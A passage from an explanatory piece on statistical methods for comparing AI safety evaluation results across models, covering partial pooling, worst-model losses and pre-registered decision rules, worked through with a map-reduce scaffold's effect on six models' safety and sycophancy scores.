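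Luettgau and colleagues reply that a prior at least makes an assumption explicit, so others can criticise it. They recommend mild priors and checking what results the priors imply before fitting the model. The most useful safeguard is to repeat the analysis with other plausible values. For the seventh model under map-reduce, changing τ across its 95% interval moves the estimate from −5.5 to −0.7 points, so reporting only −4.0 would make the result look far more certain than it is.

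The second objection is that related models are not exchangeable, so the evaluator shouldn't draw the estimate for, say, a new version of Llama 4 towards the average of all six models. The evaluator can address this by adding a group-level predictor, such as the model's developer, size or kind of training. The analysis then draws each estimate towards the value expected for models of that kind. This requires several models of each kind, but Gringras's six models each come from a different developer.

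The most serious objection to partial pooling in safety work is that it can hide the one fragile model that a decision depends on. If the seventh model had lost 35 points on its 50 questions, the partially pooled estimate would be a loss of about 18. Halving the loss is sensible if extreme results are usually luck. But if this model has an unusual weakness, the estimate could be badly wrong, and a developer with a limit of 20 points might approve the model. Luettgau and colleagues' equivalence rule would make this worse, because they treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. That can easily happen when there are few data and pooling has drawn the estimates together.

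Evaluators should therefore show the unpooled estimate next to the partially pooled one. A large gap between them is a reason to collect more data on that model. With 500 questions and the same observed loss, the partially pooled estimate would be about −31 points, so the choice of method would matter much less.

### When the worst model matters most

Gains in one model don't always make up for losses in another. If a company lets its customers use a scaffold with any of six models, the customers who choose the worst one don't benefit from gains in the others. The same applies if an attacker can choose which model to target. In these cases the evaluator should report the largest loss as well as the average, or instead of it.

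The worst observed result is usually too pessimistic, because it tends to reflect unfavourable sampling error as well as a real loss. Suppose six models each have a true loss of 7 points. If each estimate has a standard error of 9, the worst of the six will show a loss of about 18 points on average. With 20 models, it will be about 24. An evaluator who tests more models will therefore tend to observe a larger worst loss, even if the true loss is the same for every model.

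The exaggeration is small when the estimates are precise. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6 has the largest loss, at 15.5 points, and partial pooling would reduce it by only about 0.2. With a Bonferroni correction for six models, the interval for that loss is about 12.5 to 18.5 points. It isn't clear that Opus is the worst, since DeepSeek V3.2 lost 15.1 points and the difference is well within chance error.

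For noisier data, the best remedy is to test the worst model again on new questions. The second result doesn't have the same bias, because the evaluator didn't select it for being bad. Even a precise estimate of the worst model's performance doesn't limit how badly an untested model could do.

### Fixing the rules in advance

Evaluators must choose weights, exclusions and wording, and they can easily favour the choices that give a clearer result. In *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Wang (2026) set out their rules before collecting any results. They plan to test how the prompt's language and the language a model reasons in affect accuracy and cost. The study will cover English and seven other languages, using three checkpoints (fixed versions of models) from separate lines of development.

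They will report estimates for each checkpoint and language first. The average will give equal weight to the three checkpoints and the seven non-English languages, and they describe it as a summary of that set and not of models or languages in general. They also say in advance what will happen to a claim about the average's direction:

- They will call it stable if it keeps its direction whenever they leave out one checkpoint or one type of task, and no interval supports an important effect the other way.
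- If some of those averages cross zero but stay within the smallest effect they care about, they will downgrade it to an average effect that varies.
- If an average reverses by more than that, they will withdraw the claim about direction.

The original average always stays in the report, and a favourable subgroup result can't turn a failed claim into a supported one. The planned smallest effect of interest for accuracy is 2 percentage points.

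In Gringras's sycophancy results under map-reduce, for example, the equal-weight average over five models is +0.5 points, but it is −4.1 without Llama 4 and +4.8 without Opus. Because the average reverses by more than 2 points, the rule would require Zhu and Wang to withdraw any claim that map-reduce reduces sycophancy on average. The rule will be cruder in their own study, because leaving out one of three checkpoints leaves only two.

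### From the claim to the wording

The choices can be made in a fixed order, shown here with Gringras's map-reduce results.

1. Write down the claim, the weights and the equivalence margin before seeing the results. Here the claim is about the average change in measured safety over the six tested models, with equal weights and a margin of ±2 points.
2. Check each model's data and estimate its effect. The six effects range from −15.5 to +0.9 points, each with a margin of error of about 2 to 3 points. The checks turn up two problems that the report has to mention: the scaffold usually removed the answer options from the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro has results for only three of the four benchmarks.
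3. Measure how much the effects differ and look for sign reversals. τ is about 7 points, more than three times the margin. Across all benchmarks the data don't establish a sign reversal, but on the sycophancy questions they do.
4. Decide how far to pool. The claim is about an average, so the evaluator can report one, and it is −7.0 points. Leaving out each model in turn gives averages from −8.6 to −5.3. Gringras also recalculated his pooled effect under 18 combinations of benchmarks, models and rules for unreadable answers, and it was statistically significant every time. But the models differ too much for the average to appear without the separate effects. The separate estimates are precise enough that partial pooling isn't needed.
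5. Decide whether the claim can go beyond the tested models. The interval for models in general runs from −14.6 to +0.6, even if the six are a random sample, so it can't.
6. Write a conclusion that claims no more than this. For example: "Across these six models, the map-reduce scaffold lowered measured safety by 7 points on average. DeepSeek V3.2 and Opus 4.6 lost about 15 points, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 lost 6 to 7, and Llama 4 and Gemini 3 Pro showed no clear change. On sycophancy questions, Opus 4.6 got worse and Llama 4 got better. Gemini 3 Pro's result leaves out those questions. Part of the overall loss may come from the scaffold removing the answer options."
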